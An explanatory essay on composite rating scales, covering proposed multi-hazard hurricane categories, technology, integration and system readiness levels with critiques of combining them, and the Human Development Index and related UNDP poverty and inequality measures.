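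Sandy was the exception among the ten costliest storms, rating only Category 2. The researchers used conditions within 100 kilometres of landfall, but most of the damage was about 150 kilometres north, around New York, where the surge alone would have rated Category 5. They intend the scale for local use, with a separate category for each place. That would have solved the problem with Sandy, but the storm would no longer have had a single number.

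### What happened when residents saw the new scale

In 2024 Mol and colleagues, including several of the new scale's designers, tested it on 4,000 residents of states along the Gulf and East coasts. They recruited participants online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant saw either the current scale or the new one, and either text alone or text with a graphic. Everyone read warnings about the same ten invented hurricanes, in random order. The table shows the storms' categories and the real storms they resembled.

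| Storm | Similar to | Wind (current scale) | Surge | Rain | New scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | Gordon, 2018 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigma | Bertha, 1996 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Omega | Alex, 2010 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tau | Fran, 1996 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Chi | Irma, 2017 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nu | Florence, 2018 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Psi | Sally, 2020 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Phi | Katrina, 2005 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
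| Rho | Emily, 2005 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Theta | Wilma, 2005 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In nine of the ten storms, the new category is the highest of the three. Only Theta gets the surcharge, so we learn little about it from the experiment.

All the warnings gave the wind in miles per hour, the surge in feet and the rain in inches. After each one, participants named the storm's main hazard, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to leave, and ticked the precautions they would take at home.

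People who saw the new scale named the main hazard correctly for 3.7 storms on average, compared with 1.3 for people who saw the current one. But the question favoured the new scale, because the correct answer was always the hazard with the highest category, which the new-scale group could read in the warning. The other group had to work out for themselves whether 20 feet of surge is worse than 12 inches of rain. Scores were low in both groups, partly because the researchers accepted only one answer per storm. When they marked more leniently, the overall average rose from 2.5 to 5, and the new-scale group was still ahead.

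The effect on evacuation was smaller. Four storms (Nu, Psi, Phi and Theta) rated at least two categories higher on the new scale. For these storms, the average intention to leave was 4.3 with the new scale and 4.1 with the current one. Mol and colleagues expected no difference for Sigma and Tau, which had the same category on both scales, but the new-scale group was less willing to leave, at 2.7 compared with 3.1. This drop was about twice as large as the rise for the four more dangerous storms.

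Mol and colleagues suggest that a surge of 8 feet sounds alarming until a warning labels it "Category 2". If fewer people leave for a mild storm, there could be fewer needless evacuations. But Tau had winds of 120 mph, which makes it a major hurricane, and many people treat Category 3 as the point at which to leave. The researchers want this result studied further before anyone relies on it.

The researchers compared planned precautions for the same four storms. The new-scale group planned to use sandbags in 3.24 of them on average, and the other group in 3.16. This difference was not significant at the researchers' strict threshold of 0.005 (*p* = 0.009), but a second test could not rule out a meaningful effect, so they call the result inconclusive. As they had predicted, the two groups hardly differed in their plans to protect windows. Adding a graphic did not significantly change evacuation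 intentions.

An analysis of all ten storms was more favourable to the new scale. With it, plans to use sandbags rose more steeply as the rain or surge category increased, by an extra two percentage points per category for rain and one for surge. People who named rain as the main hazard were about 15 points more likely to plan sandbags. But Mol and colleagues did not control who named which hazard, so people who take floods seriously may have been more likely both to name rain and to plan sandbags.

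A more basic limitation is that the experiment cannot show whether the total or the separate categories helped. The new-scale group saw four categories for each storm, one for each hazard and a total, while the other group saw only the wind category. The improvement in naming the main hazard probably came from the separate categories, because a total of 5 could mean rain, as with Psi, or surge, as with Rho. The changes in evacuation plans could have come from either. Two more groups, one shown only the total and the other only the three separate categories, would have helped to settle the question.

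Mol and colleagues conclude that forecasters should strongly consider a scale that covers all the main hazards. Their data support labelling each hazard more strongly than merging them, but even that support comes from what people said they would do when no storm was approaching.

### Does the scale need a Category 6?

Category 5 has no upper limit, so Wehner and Kossin explored ending it at 192 mph and calling anything stronger a Category 6. Wind at 192 mph pushes on a building with about 50 per cent more force than wind at 157 mph, the bottom of Category 5.

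Of the 197 Category 5 storms worldwide between 1980 and 2021, five exceeded 192 mph, all in the last nine years of the record. Four were in the western Pacific and one, Patricia, in the eastern Pacific. Wehner and Kossin also estimate that the chance of ocean and air conditions that could support such winds has more than doubled since 1979. They say they want to draw attention to the growing risk from wind and are not proposing a change to the scale.

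Their Category 6 has little in common with the one on the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale. Bloemendaal and colleagues rated Wilma and Michael, two Atlantic hurricanes with severe water hazards, Category 6 on that scale. Neither is among the five storms with winds above 192 mph. If both scales came into use, "Category 6" would have two meanings.

According to WPTV's *Dial it up to Category 6*, the hurricane expert Kerry Emanuel thought Wehner and Kossin had made a strong case but considered a change unlikely. Michael Brennan, director of the National Hurricane Center, pointed out that Category 5 already means catastrophic damage. In WPLG's *New study contemplates a climate-fueled Category 6 future* (2024), he also noted that a sixth category would not change the precautions people or officials take.

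This seems right for evacuations. If officials already order everyone at risk to leave for a Category 5, a higher category wouldn't change the order. An extra level in a trigger is useful only if it leads to an extra response. Engineers and climate researchers have other uses for the distinction, but they can use the wind speed itself.

### Why forecasters kept the old scale

Brennan's main objection applies to any new headline number. Thirty years ago, he said, a storm's current strength was "basically all we could tell you". Forecasters can now predict a storm's path and hazards, and the center tries not to emphasise the scale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists consider a Category 6 for an era of mega hurricanes* (2024). A better overall score could draw attention back to a single number while the center is trying to direct it to the separate hazards.

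The old scale is also simple and familiar. Eos (2015) listed Katrina's ratings on several alternatives: 4.9 on an energy scale that stops just below 6, 6.6 on a damage scale from 1 to 10, and 14.5 on a hazard index that runs to about 15. These ratings mean little to someone who doesn't know the ranges. A composite also needs surge and rain forecasts for each place. Mol and colleagues don't see this as a serious obstacle, since US hurricane warnings often include such forecasts already.

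Even Kantha, one of the current scale's sharpest critics, argues that no single index can represent a storm's intensity, its wind damage and its surge, and that forecasters should publish separate indices side by side. He disagrees with the center mostly about the form these indices should take, since the center decided against a surge scale.

The center's position is weakened by its inability to control which number people notice. Wehner and Kossin cite research suggesting that people still pay most attention to the category, even when it comes with other information. Jennifer Collins, who helped design the composite scale, told Live Science in *'Now is the time'* that people who hear "only" a tropical storm or a Category 1 too often see no cause for concern. Giving surge and rain their own categories in existing warnings might help. But the results for Sigma and Tau suggest that a low category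 can make people less willing to leave, even when the warning also gives the water depth.

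## Technology readiness levels and the integration they did not measure

Engineers rate new technologies by technology readiness level (TRL), which describes the maturity of one component, such as a sensor or a valve. The scale has a gap much like the hurricane category's, because it does not separately rate how well the component works with the parts around it.

NASA developed the scale in the 1970s, partly because researchers and mission planners disagreed about when a technology was ready. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that the scale first appeared outside the agency in 1989, with seven levels, and that NASA published a nine-level version in 1995.

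| Level | What engineers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application |
| 3 | Proved the concept by analysis and experiment |
| 4 | Made components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Made components work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system or subsystem in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system in its operational environment |
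| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Used the actual system successfully in missions |

A relevant environment, such as a high-fidelity laboratory, imitates the conditions of real use. An operational environment is one where the technology is used, such as an aircraft in flight.

The US Department of Defense has required the levels in new procurement programmes since 2001. Oil companies, power-equipment makers and consumer electronics firms use them too, and the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme used them to decide which projects could apply for funding. Much of their appeal is that they give researchers and engineers a common language. A research group can promise to hand over a component at level 6, and the engineers who receive it know roughly what to expect.

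### A readiness level as a gate

In US defence procurement, Milestone B is the decision that lets a major weapons programme enter full development. Under the law in force at the start of 2024, as published by FindLaw, the responsible official could not approve a programme without certifying that its technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". The provision doesn't mention a level, but the Defense Department interprets it as requiring TRL 6, according to *The TRA Tool* (Popovich, 2025), a presentation by a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman. NASA recommends the same level before a project's preliminary design review.

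Higher numbers are better on this scale, so a missed alarm lets an immature technology through the gate and a false alarm holds back one that would have worked.

Congress loosened the requirement in December 2024. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* now requires the official to confirm that the demonstration was among the factors considered. The older law let officials waive the certification for critical national security objectives, but budget documents then had to state prominently that the programme had not met the requirements. Congress deleted both the waiver and the disclosure rule. An official can now apparently approve a programme with an undemonstrated technology, without a waiver, as long as the written record shows that the official considered whether it had been demonstrated, which makes the readiness level somewhat less of a trigger and more a source of information.

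Some evidence suggests that programmes do better when they wait for mature technology. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 defence programmes. Those whose technology had reached at least level 7 when system development began finished almost on time and on budget. The others overran their development budgets by 32 per cent on average and finished 20 months late. But programmes that depend on unproven technology are probably more ambitious, and might have overrun even if they had waited. Level 7 is also one level higher than the gate requires, though the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had recommended it. Another study cited in the same review found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and how well a programme performed.

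A gate at level 6 also gives people a reason to claim that level. Popovich notes that technologies at level 6 or above generally avoid scrutiny, and that there are many ways to claim progress, such as counting an earlier product as the prototype or redefining "relevant environment". People tend to overstate levels in sales material and can understate them in funding requests.

Gates can also produce false alarms. The National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) summarises a workshop on whether the US Army should adopt another scale. One speaker, Allen Farrington of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said that requiring a certain level by a certain review limits how much new technology gets into missions.

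### What a readiness level leaves out

A component that has flown many times can be at level 9 and still fail to work with the other components in a new spacecraft. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because two pieces of ground software that each worked on their own used different units. One supplied thruster data in imperial units and the other read them as metric.

The readiness scale partly accounts for integration. Level 4 requires basic components to work together, and level 6 moves from components to a system or subsystem. At the National Academies workshop, the committee's chair, Paul Gaffney, pointed out that, according to GAO's guide, many experts believe the levels already capture integration. But readers cannot tell which connection is weak from a single level for each component.

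*Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels* (Ross, 2016), an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, cites the F-35 fighter as a programme that advanced before its interfaces were ready. Late in the aircraft's development, problems with interfaces and components were still emerging and kept it from full operational capability. Some of these problems were in the components themselves, so better measurement of the interfaces would have revealed only some of them.

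Manufacturing is a separate difficulty. Ross notes that early aeroplane makers built their machines one at a time with equipment for making bicycles. The aeroplanes flew, but nobody could yet produce them in large numbers.

A level also doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach. Two components at level 5 look equally mature, even if one needs a few more months of testing and the other depends on a material that nobody knows how to make. Managers who schedule a project by its levels could easily treat the two as equal risks.

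### What engineers complain about

*Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) studied these gaps through interviews and a survey. The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven organisations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They listed 15 challenges from the interviews. An engineer at Alstom, which makes power systems, did not consider a technology ready "unless it integrates with what's around it". A technology manager at BP blamed poor management of interfaces for many of the big mistakes he had seen in 18 years.

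In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) then asked a larger group to rank the challenges. Each participant saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every challenge appeared five times, so its score could range from −5 (always picked as least critical) to 5 (always picked as most critical). The table shows the average scores of the top four challenges, the two about reaching the next level, and the bottom one.

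| Challenge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Levels rate components separately, without guidance on integration | 1.83 |
| Levels do not rate the interfaces between components | 1.47 |
| Levels suit new systems better than modified ones or new environments | 1.30 |
| There is no measure of the whole system's maturity | 0.88 |
| It is unclear how likely a technology is to reach the next level | 0.35 |
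| It is unclear how much effort the next level will take | 0.26 |
| There is no agreed way to display the levels visually | −2.67 |

In a famous example of the third challenge, guidance software that had worked on Europe's Ariane 4 rocket failed in 1996 on the first flight of Ariane 5, which followed a different flight path.

The ranking comes from 113 people who completed the questionnaire, which Tomaschek and colleagues sent to about 5,370 members of a professional society for systems engineers and also posted online. Systems engineers work on integration, so it isn't surprising that they ranked it highest. Component designers might have ranked the challenges differently. The list did not include manufacturing, so the survey can't show how much manufacturing worries people.

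In the fourth complaint, many of these engineers asked for another headline number, this time for the whole system, even though they knew that a single level hides the connections between components.

### More scales for the missing dimensions

The integration readiness level (IRL), which rates each connection between two components, is the most direct response to the top two complaints. *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Forbes and colleagues, 2009) describes nine levels. At level 1, engineers have identified the interface. At level 3, the two technologies can exchange data and interpret it. Level 6 requires a specification of what the data mean, including the units, which were the source of the Mars Climate Orbiter's failure. At level 9, the connection has worked in real missions. Sauser and colleagues warn that many failed integrations never get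 past level 3, because people assume that two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information.

When researchers applied the integration levels to past projects, including the Mars Climate Orbiter and Ariane 5, the levels highlighted weak integration. This is encouraging, but people who already know why a project failed also know which connection to examine. A more convincing test would rate the connections in current projects and then see which ones caused trouble.

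The early definitions also suited software better than hardware. Their designers had started from a standard model of computer networks. Ross objected that interfaces can also be mechanical, thermal or electrical. Newer definitions more closely resemble those of the technology readiness levels. Popovich doubts that one number can describe an interface that is, for example, both mechanical and electrical.

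Manufacturing readiness levels reached the defence community in 2005, but Joseph Fernandez of Sandia National Laboratories reported that they had not been used as broadly as technology readiness levels. The U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments* now requires a review before Milestone B to identify any critical technologies or manufacturing processes not yet demonstrated in a relevant environment. The review produces a list of specific weaknesses, and a high score elsewhere cannot offset them.

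Some engineers use the advancement degree of difficulty to rate how hard the next step will be. Steven Hirshorn, a chief engineer at NASA, told the National Academies workshop that any discussion of risk should include it alongside the technology readiness level. Engineers could use the two measures together to distinguish a component that needs a few months of testing from one that needs a new material.

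### One formula for the whole system

Brian Sauser and his colleagues also proposed a system readiness level (SRL), which combines the technology and integration levels into one number. Magnaye, Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez (2009), in *Using a System Maturity Scale*, calculate it in two steps. They first divide all the levels by 9, so that the highest becomes 1. Each component *i* then gets a score:

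SRL<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*n*<sub>*i*</sub>) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *I*<sub>*ij*</sub> *T*<sub>*j*</sub>

*T*<sub>*j*</sub> is the technology level of component *j*, and *I*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the integration level of the connection between *i* and *j*. A component counts as perfectly integrated with itself, so *I*<sub>*ii*</sub> is 1. If *i* and *j* have no connection, *I*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 0. *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of connections component *i* has, including the one to itself. The system's score is the average of the component scores.

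Suppose a spacecraft has a power supply, a camera and a computer, all at technology level 9 from earlier missions. The power supply works perfectly with the other two components, so those connections are at integration level 9. But the camera and the computer have never exchanged data, and engineers have only identified the interface between them, so that connection is at integration level 1.

| Component | Calculation | Score |
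|---|---|---|
| Power supply | (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 | 1.00 |
| Camera | (1 + 1 + 1/9) ÷ 3 | 0.70 |
| Computer | (1 + 1 + 1/9) ÷ 3 | 0.70 |
| Whole system | average of the three | 0.80 |

Magnaye and colleagues suggest a range of scores for each phase of a project, and 0.80 falls in the range for "Production & Deployment". By this measure, the spacecraft would be ready to build even though its computer could not receive any pictures.

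If all three connections were at level 6 instead, the score would be 0.78, which falls in the earlier development phase. The formula therefore rates a spacecraft with one barely started connection as more ready than one whose parts can all exchange properly labelled data.

The problem gets worse as systems grow. A system of ten components at level 9, each connected to all the others, would score 0.98 even if one connection were at level 1 and the rest at 9. That score is well inside the range for a system already in use.

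Magnaye and colleagues describe their ranges as notional and expect each programme to set its own. A manager could demand a higher score before production, but there is very little room above 0.98. Magnaye and colleagues also propose a project-planning model that finds the best way to reach a target score with limited resources. A planner using it might leave the most expensive connection until last, because cheaper improvements elsewhere can raise the total just as much.

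### Can anyone multiply readiness levels?

Edouard Kujawski, a systems engineer then at the Naval Postgraduate School, called the formula "misleading and therefore worse than useless" in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (2010). One of his reasons was that strong components can hide a weak one. In one of his examples, a component's score rises from 0.59 to 0.73 when it gains a perfect connection to a more mature component. Its own technology level is 6 out of 9, or 0.67, so it looks more mature as part of the system than alone.

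Kujawski's more basic objection, in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), is that readiness levels are ordinal. They rank technologies but do not specify the distances between levels. Level 6 is higher than level 3, but nothing in the definitions makes it twice as high. Multiplication and averaging need those distances, so Kujawski considers the result meaningless.

In the spacecraft example, dividing by 9 gives integration level 6 a value of two-thirds. Someone else could reasonably decide that level 6 is three-quarters of the way to a proven connection, without changing the values of levels 1 and 9 or the order of the levels. The spacecraft with three connections at level 6 would then score 0.83 instead of 0.78, which puts it ahead of the one with the barely started connection. Which spacecraft looks more ready therefore depends on a choice that the definitions do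 not specify.

Sauser replied in an email, reproduced in Kujawski's 2010 slides, that the tool had been working well for the people who used it to manage projects. Magnaye and colleagues also say that managers should compare a system's score only with its own earlier scores or with those of a very similar system.

This is a reasonable defence of the score as a rough progress report. If the set of connections stays the same and no level falls, the score can't fall, whatever the distances between levels, and it rises when engineers make progress. But the size of the increase has no clear meaning, and the defence does not justify using a fixed score as a gate. Satisfied users are also weak evidence, since a manager may like a simple number without knowing whether it predicts delays.

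Kujawski suggested two simpler summaries. One is a table that counts the components and connections at each level. The other gives the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level as a pair, which for the spacecraft would be 9 and 1. Finding the lowest level requires only that the levels be ordered, so the pair avoids his objection, and it makes the missing connection obvious. Kujawski acknowledged that neither summary estimates how much time or money the remaining work will take. Popovich added that taking the lowest level also oversimplifies. A system with one component at level 5 and the rest at 9 gets the same result as a system with everything at 5, although the first may need far less work.

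Ross tried to repair the formula by multiplying each component's technology level by its manufacturing level and the average level of its connections, with each of the last two divided by the value expected at that stage of development. The system score equals the average technology level if manufacturing and connections are at their expected levels, and is lower if they lag. Assuming manufacturing is fully mature, the spacecraft would score about 7.2 against an average technology level of 9, and managers would see from the gap that they should not proceed.

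The comparison is an improvement because managers can see that something other than the components is holding the system back. But Ross still multiplies ordinal levels and averages across components. In the ten-component system, the gap would shrink to about 0.2, so managers would have to treat even a gap that small as a warning.

### How far the additions have spread

At the time of the National Academies workshop, 18 years after Sauser and his colleagues first proposed the system score, the Army still did not formally use integration levels. Hirshorn had counted 41 readiness and maturity scales in use and suspected there were many more. NASA's official policy included only the technology level.

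Organisations that care about integration often check it in other ways. NASA uses documents that specify how components must connect, and tests the assembled system extensively. Lockheed Martin uses similar documents and early interface tests, and treats integration levels informally. A retired Boeing vice president said that integration levels had helped the company find problems at key interfaces early. This account doesn't compare similar projects with and without the levels, so the benefit could have come from the early tests that the levels encouraged.

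Several members of the workshop's planning committee thought the levels could help managers but warned against requiring them, fearing extra cost and delay. Farrington and Richard Overstreet, who develops atomic clocks at Microchip, saw the paperwork involved as a burden on laboratory work, although Overstreet accepted that it had some value for funders.

Speakers were also sceptical of a combined formula. Hirshorn did not find an equation practical or useful. Jane Pinelis, a member of the planning committee, said the weights would differ between missions and that one formula for all of them could be dangerous. Robert Larino, a Defense Department official, wanted separate measures that break a complex system into manageable parts, and cautioned against putting too much into any one measure. His department was nevertheless working on a broader framework of "operational readiness levels" that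 would cover technical maturity, integration and the risk from missing tests.

There is still demand for a single total. Popovich warned in a 2025 presentation that combining component levels can mislead, yet his software calculates the lowest technology level, the average and the system readiness score. It also lists the components at the lowest level and shows the integration level of each connection, so an engineer can trace a poor total to its cause.

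Speakers in the workshop's session on artificial intelligence raised a further problem with common scales. Scott Fisher, whose company was the lead integrator for Project Maven, a military AI programme, said that generic integration levels did not help with AI at all and that he would prefer levels for particular kinds of AI work. Navy captain Xavier Lugo, who led a Defense Department task force, saw some value in comparing technologies on the same scale but warned that "an 8 in hardware doesn't mean the same in AI".

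The Jet Propulsion Laboratory stopped using the numbers even for technology readiness. Farrington said that people there had interpreted the levels differently, so reviewers now use the definitions to guide discussion and explain in words how mature a technology is.

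## The Human Development Index and what averaging conceals

The system readiness score could hide one bad connection in an average. Economists have argued for longer about a similar problem in the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines a country's health, schooling and income into a number between 0 and 1. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) first published it in 1990 as an alternative to income per head, then the usual summary of how well a country was doing. A country can be rich even though many of its people leave school early or die young. In 2023 Brunei ranked 9th in the world by income per head but 60th on the HDI, according to UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025).

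The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq developed the index, according to Wikipedia's *Human Development Index*. His friend Amartya Sen, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, at first doubted that one number could represent something as complicated as human development. Sen recalled that Haq wanted a measure "of the same level of vulgarity" as national income, but one that took more account of how people live. Haq thought that a long table of social statistics would never draw attention away from a single income figure. His argument was about what people notice, so it doesn't establish whether the number is a good summary.

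### From four statistics to one number

The formula uses four statistics. Life expectancy covers health. Two figures cover education: the years of schooling a child starting school now can expect, and the average years adults aged 25 and over have completed. Income is measured as national income per head, adjusted for price differences between countries.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for each statistic and convert a country's figure into an index between them:

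index = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The table applies this to India, using the 2025 figures UNDP published on 1 December 2026. IANS's *India's entry into high human development category follows 35 years of steady gains* (2026) reported them.

| Statistic | Minimum | Maximum | India | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 | 85 | 72.5 | 0.808 |
| Expected schooling (years) | 0 | 18 | 13 | 0.722 |
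| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 | 15 | 7.3 | 0.487 |
| Income per head (2021 dollars) | 100 | 75,000 | 10,332 | 0.701 |

For income, UNDP takes the logarithm of all three values first, because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Income above $75,000 adds nothing. The two schooling indices average 0.604, and the HDI is the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

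HDI = (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.699

UNDP's published figure is 0.700, and rounding in the table's inputs is enough to explain the difference. But 0.700 is also the minimum for UNDP's "high human development" group, which India has just entered for the first time.

UNDP also revises old figures as better data arrive. *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700* (Bhagatkar, 2026) notes that UNDP put India's 2023 value at 0.685 in last year's report and at 0.692 in this year's. That revision is seven times as large as the gain of 0.001 that moved India into the high human development group. Because the group is only a label, the third decimal place matters much less than it would if a country lost aid on reaching 0.700.

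### Why UNDP stopped adding and started multiplying

In 2010 UNDP switched from the ordinary average of the three dimensions to the geometric mean, to make it harder for a high income to offset poor health. At the same time it replaced literacy and enrolment rates with years of schooling.

The new rule makes little difference to most countries' scores. India's three dimensions are fairly even, and their ordinary average would be 0.704. The rule matters more for Brunei, which had the same HDI as Kazakhstan in 2023.

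| | Health | Education | Income | Ordinary average | Published HDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.837 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.837 |

An ordinary average would have put Brunei about 0.01 ahead of Kazakhstan, or roughly five places higher in the ranking. The geometric mean lowers the score of a country whose results are uneven across the index's components, and the two countries tie at 0.837. But someone who sees only that score cannot tell that Brunei has more than twice Kazakhstan's income per head, or that Kazakhstan's adults have had three more years of school.

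The geometric mean lowers the score of an uneven profile, which suits a measure of achievement better than a measure of danger. If the three columns were hazards, Brunei would have one at the top of the scale but would still be rated no more dangerous than Kazakhstan. AI indices that use the same formula have the same drawback.

Within the education dimension, UNDP still takes the ordinary average of the two schooling figures rather than their geometric mean, so children's expected schooling can fully offset their parents' lack of education. UNDP considers this fair to countries where few adults went to school but which are now trying to enrol every child. The choice lifts India out of the medium group. With a geometric mean for education too, which UNDP used from 2010 until 2014, India would score about 0.695 and remain in that group.

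### What the formula implies about a year of life

Any formula that lets one dimension offset another implies a rate of exchange between them. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per head would raise a country's HDI as much as one more year of life expectancy would.

For small changes, the answer follows from the geometric mean. The score depends on the percentage change in each dimension. One more year of life raises the health index by a fraction 1 ÷ (*L* − 20), where *L* is life expectancy. One more dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1 ÷ (*Y* ln(*Y*/*Y*<sub>min</sub>)), where *Y* is income per head and *Y*<sub>min</sub> the minimum in the formula. Dividing the first by the second gives the implied value of a year:

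*V* = *Y* ln(*Y*/*Y*<sub>min</sub>) ÷ (*L* − 20)

In the 2010 data, the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy ranged from 51 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in Qatar. Zimbabwe's score would therefore have stayed the same if its people had lost a year of life expectancy and gained 51 cents each in annual income. Ravallion worried that a little economic growth could raise a poor country's HDI even while its health system collapsed.

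Part of this gap predates the geometric mean. Under the previous formula, an extra year of life was worth about 10 per cent of annual income in any country below the income ceiling, or about $18 in Zimbabwe. The geometric mean cut that to 51 cents because Zimbabwe's income of $176 was barely above the minimum, which UNDP had set at $163. Its income index was therefore close to zero, so a few more dollars raised it by a large percentage. The 51-cent figure depended a good deal on where UNDP had set the minimum. A year later UNDP lowered the minimum to $100, which alone would have raised Zimbabwe's figure to about $3.70.

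For less extreme countries, the current formula implies less extreme values for a year of life. These are about $340 in Benin, $910 in India and $3,270 in Kazakhstan, or between 9 and 11 per cent of income in each.

Ravallion had the opposite objection to the value of schooling, which he thought was far too high. In India today, adding a year to both schooling figures would raise the HDI about as much as increasing income per head by roughly half. Economists usually estimate that a year of school raises a person's earnings by around a tenth.

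Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report at UNDP, defended the new formula in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011). They argued that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and that it includes income only as a stand-in for capabilities other than health and knowledge. A few extra dollars can add much more to what a very poor person can do than to what a rich person can. In the index, a year of life is therefore equivalent to thousands of dollars of income in Qatar but very few in Zimbabwe. On this view, *V* isn't the price of a life, and nobody should use it as one. The same reasoning answers the complaint about schooling, since the index counts education as valuable in itself, apart from any effect on wages.

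This seems a fair reply to the charge that UNDP puts a low value on Zimbabwean lives. But a minister or journalist who sees the HDI rise will usually conclude that life has improved, and in a very poor country the index could rise while people were dying younger. Ravallion would have preferred a formula that still limits compensation but has less extreme trade-offs. Failing that, he wanted UNDP to publish the trade-offs so that readers could judge them.

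### The measures UNDP added beside the index

The HDI uses national averages, so it cannot show how unequally people share health, schooling and income. Since 2010 UNDP has also published an inequality-adjusted HDI, which lowers a country's score on each dimension according to how unequally that dimension is distributed. The reduction is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. If two people each earn $5, both means are $5 and there is no reduction. If they earn $1 and $9, the ordinary mean is still $5 but the geometric mean is $3, so the reduction is 40 per cent.

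India's score falls from 0.700 to 0.490 on this measure, a loss of 30 per cent. Bhagatkar notes that India would rank ten places lower by the adjusted figure. The adjustment treats each dimension separately, so, as UNDP acknowledges in its notes, it cannot show whether the people with the least schooling also die youngest.

UNDP has two measures for gender. The Gender Development Index divides women's HDI by men's. India scores 0.880, mainly because UNDP estimates women's income at $5,290 a head and men's at $15,069. The ratio doesn't measure the level of development, so a country where both sexes are equally badly off would score close to 1. The Gender Inequality Index uses different statistics, including deaths in childbirth, teenage births, seats in parliament and the share of women in work.

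The planetary pressures–adjusted HDI reduces a country's score for its carbon dioxide emissions and its use of raw materials. In UNDP's worked example, China's HDI for 2023 falls from 0.797 to 0.644. The reduction depends heavily on the maximum each pressure is measured against, which UNDP sets at the highest figure any country has recorded since 1990. For emissions, that was Qatar's 76.6 tonnes per person in 1997. China emitted 8.3 tonnes per person, well above the global average of 4.5 tonnes reported by IANS, yet it scored 0.892 out of 1 for emissions. UNDP warns that the choice of maximum affects the ranking.

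UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) adds another companion to the HDI, the Nature Relationship Index, which is designed to cover something the HDI leaves out. It includes 152 countries and territories. Countries with low human development average 0.62 on it, and those with very high human development average 0.61. According to UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, people in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature and their economies do less damage to it, while richer countries emit more but protect habitats better and provide more open space in cities. Averaging hides these differences, as it does in the HDI.

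### Counting what one household lacks

A separate measure, the Multidimensional Poverty Index, starts with households instead of national averages. UNDP publishes it with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre led by Sabina Alkire, who devised its method with the economist James Foster. A household is deprived on an indicator if it does not meet that indicator's cutoff, and it counts as poor if it has enough deprivations to reach a second cutoff.

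The table applies the method to a household of four from UNDP's technical notes. A child in the family has died, and the family cooks with wood or a similar fuel.

| Indicator | A household is deprived if… | Weight | This household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | a member is undernourished | 1/6 | no |
| Child mortality | a child has died in the past five years | 1/6 | yes |
| Years of schooling | nobody old enough has completed six years | 1/6 | no |
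| School attendance | a school-age child is not in school | 1/6 | no |
| Electricity | it has none | 1/18 | no |
| Sanitation | it has no adequate toilet of its own | 1/18 | no |
| Drinking water | safe water is 30 minutes away or more, there and back | 1/18 | no |
| Housing | the floor, walls or roof are of poor materials | 1/18 | no |
| Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 | yes |
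| Assets | it has no car or truck and at most one item such as a phone or bicycle | 1/18 | no |

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Apply the cutoff for each indicator. This household falls short on two of the ten.
2. Add the weights of those two: 1/6 + 1/18 = 4/18, or 22.2 per cent.
3. Compare the total with the second cutoff, which is one-third. The household is below it, so none of its members count as poor.

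UNDP classes the family as vulnerable to poverty because its score is above one-fifth. If it also lacked electricity and safe water, its score would be exactly one-third and all four members would count as poor.

The second cutoff is a compromise between counting a household as poor if it is deprived on any one indicator and requiring it to be deprived on all ten. The first option would resemble the highest-value rule and count nearly everyone who cooks with wood as poor, while the second would count hardly anyone. There is no mathematical reason to choose one-third over other values between these extremes.

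To get a figure for a whole population, UNDP multiplies the share of people who are poor by those people's average score. In its example, three other households have 16 members in total, all poor, with an average score of 56.3 per cent. The share of poor people is 16 out of 20, so the index is 0.80 × 0.563 = 0.45. Because of the multiplication, the index would rise if a poor family lost its electricity, whereas a simple headcount would not change.

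The index does not count deprivations in households below the second cutoff. Fifteen of the 20 people in the example live in a household that has lost a child, but the index counts only 11 of them. Ravallion also criticised the weights, asking how anyone could defend giving a child's death a weight of 1/6, the same as a dirt floor, a wood stove and a lack of household goods combined.

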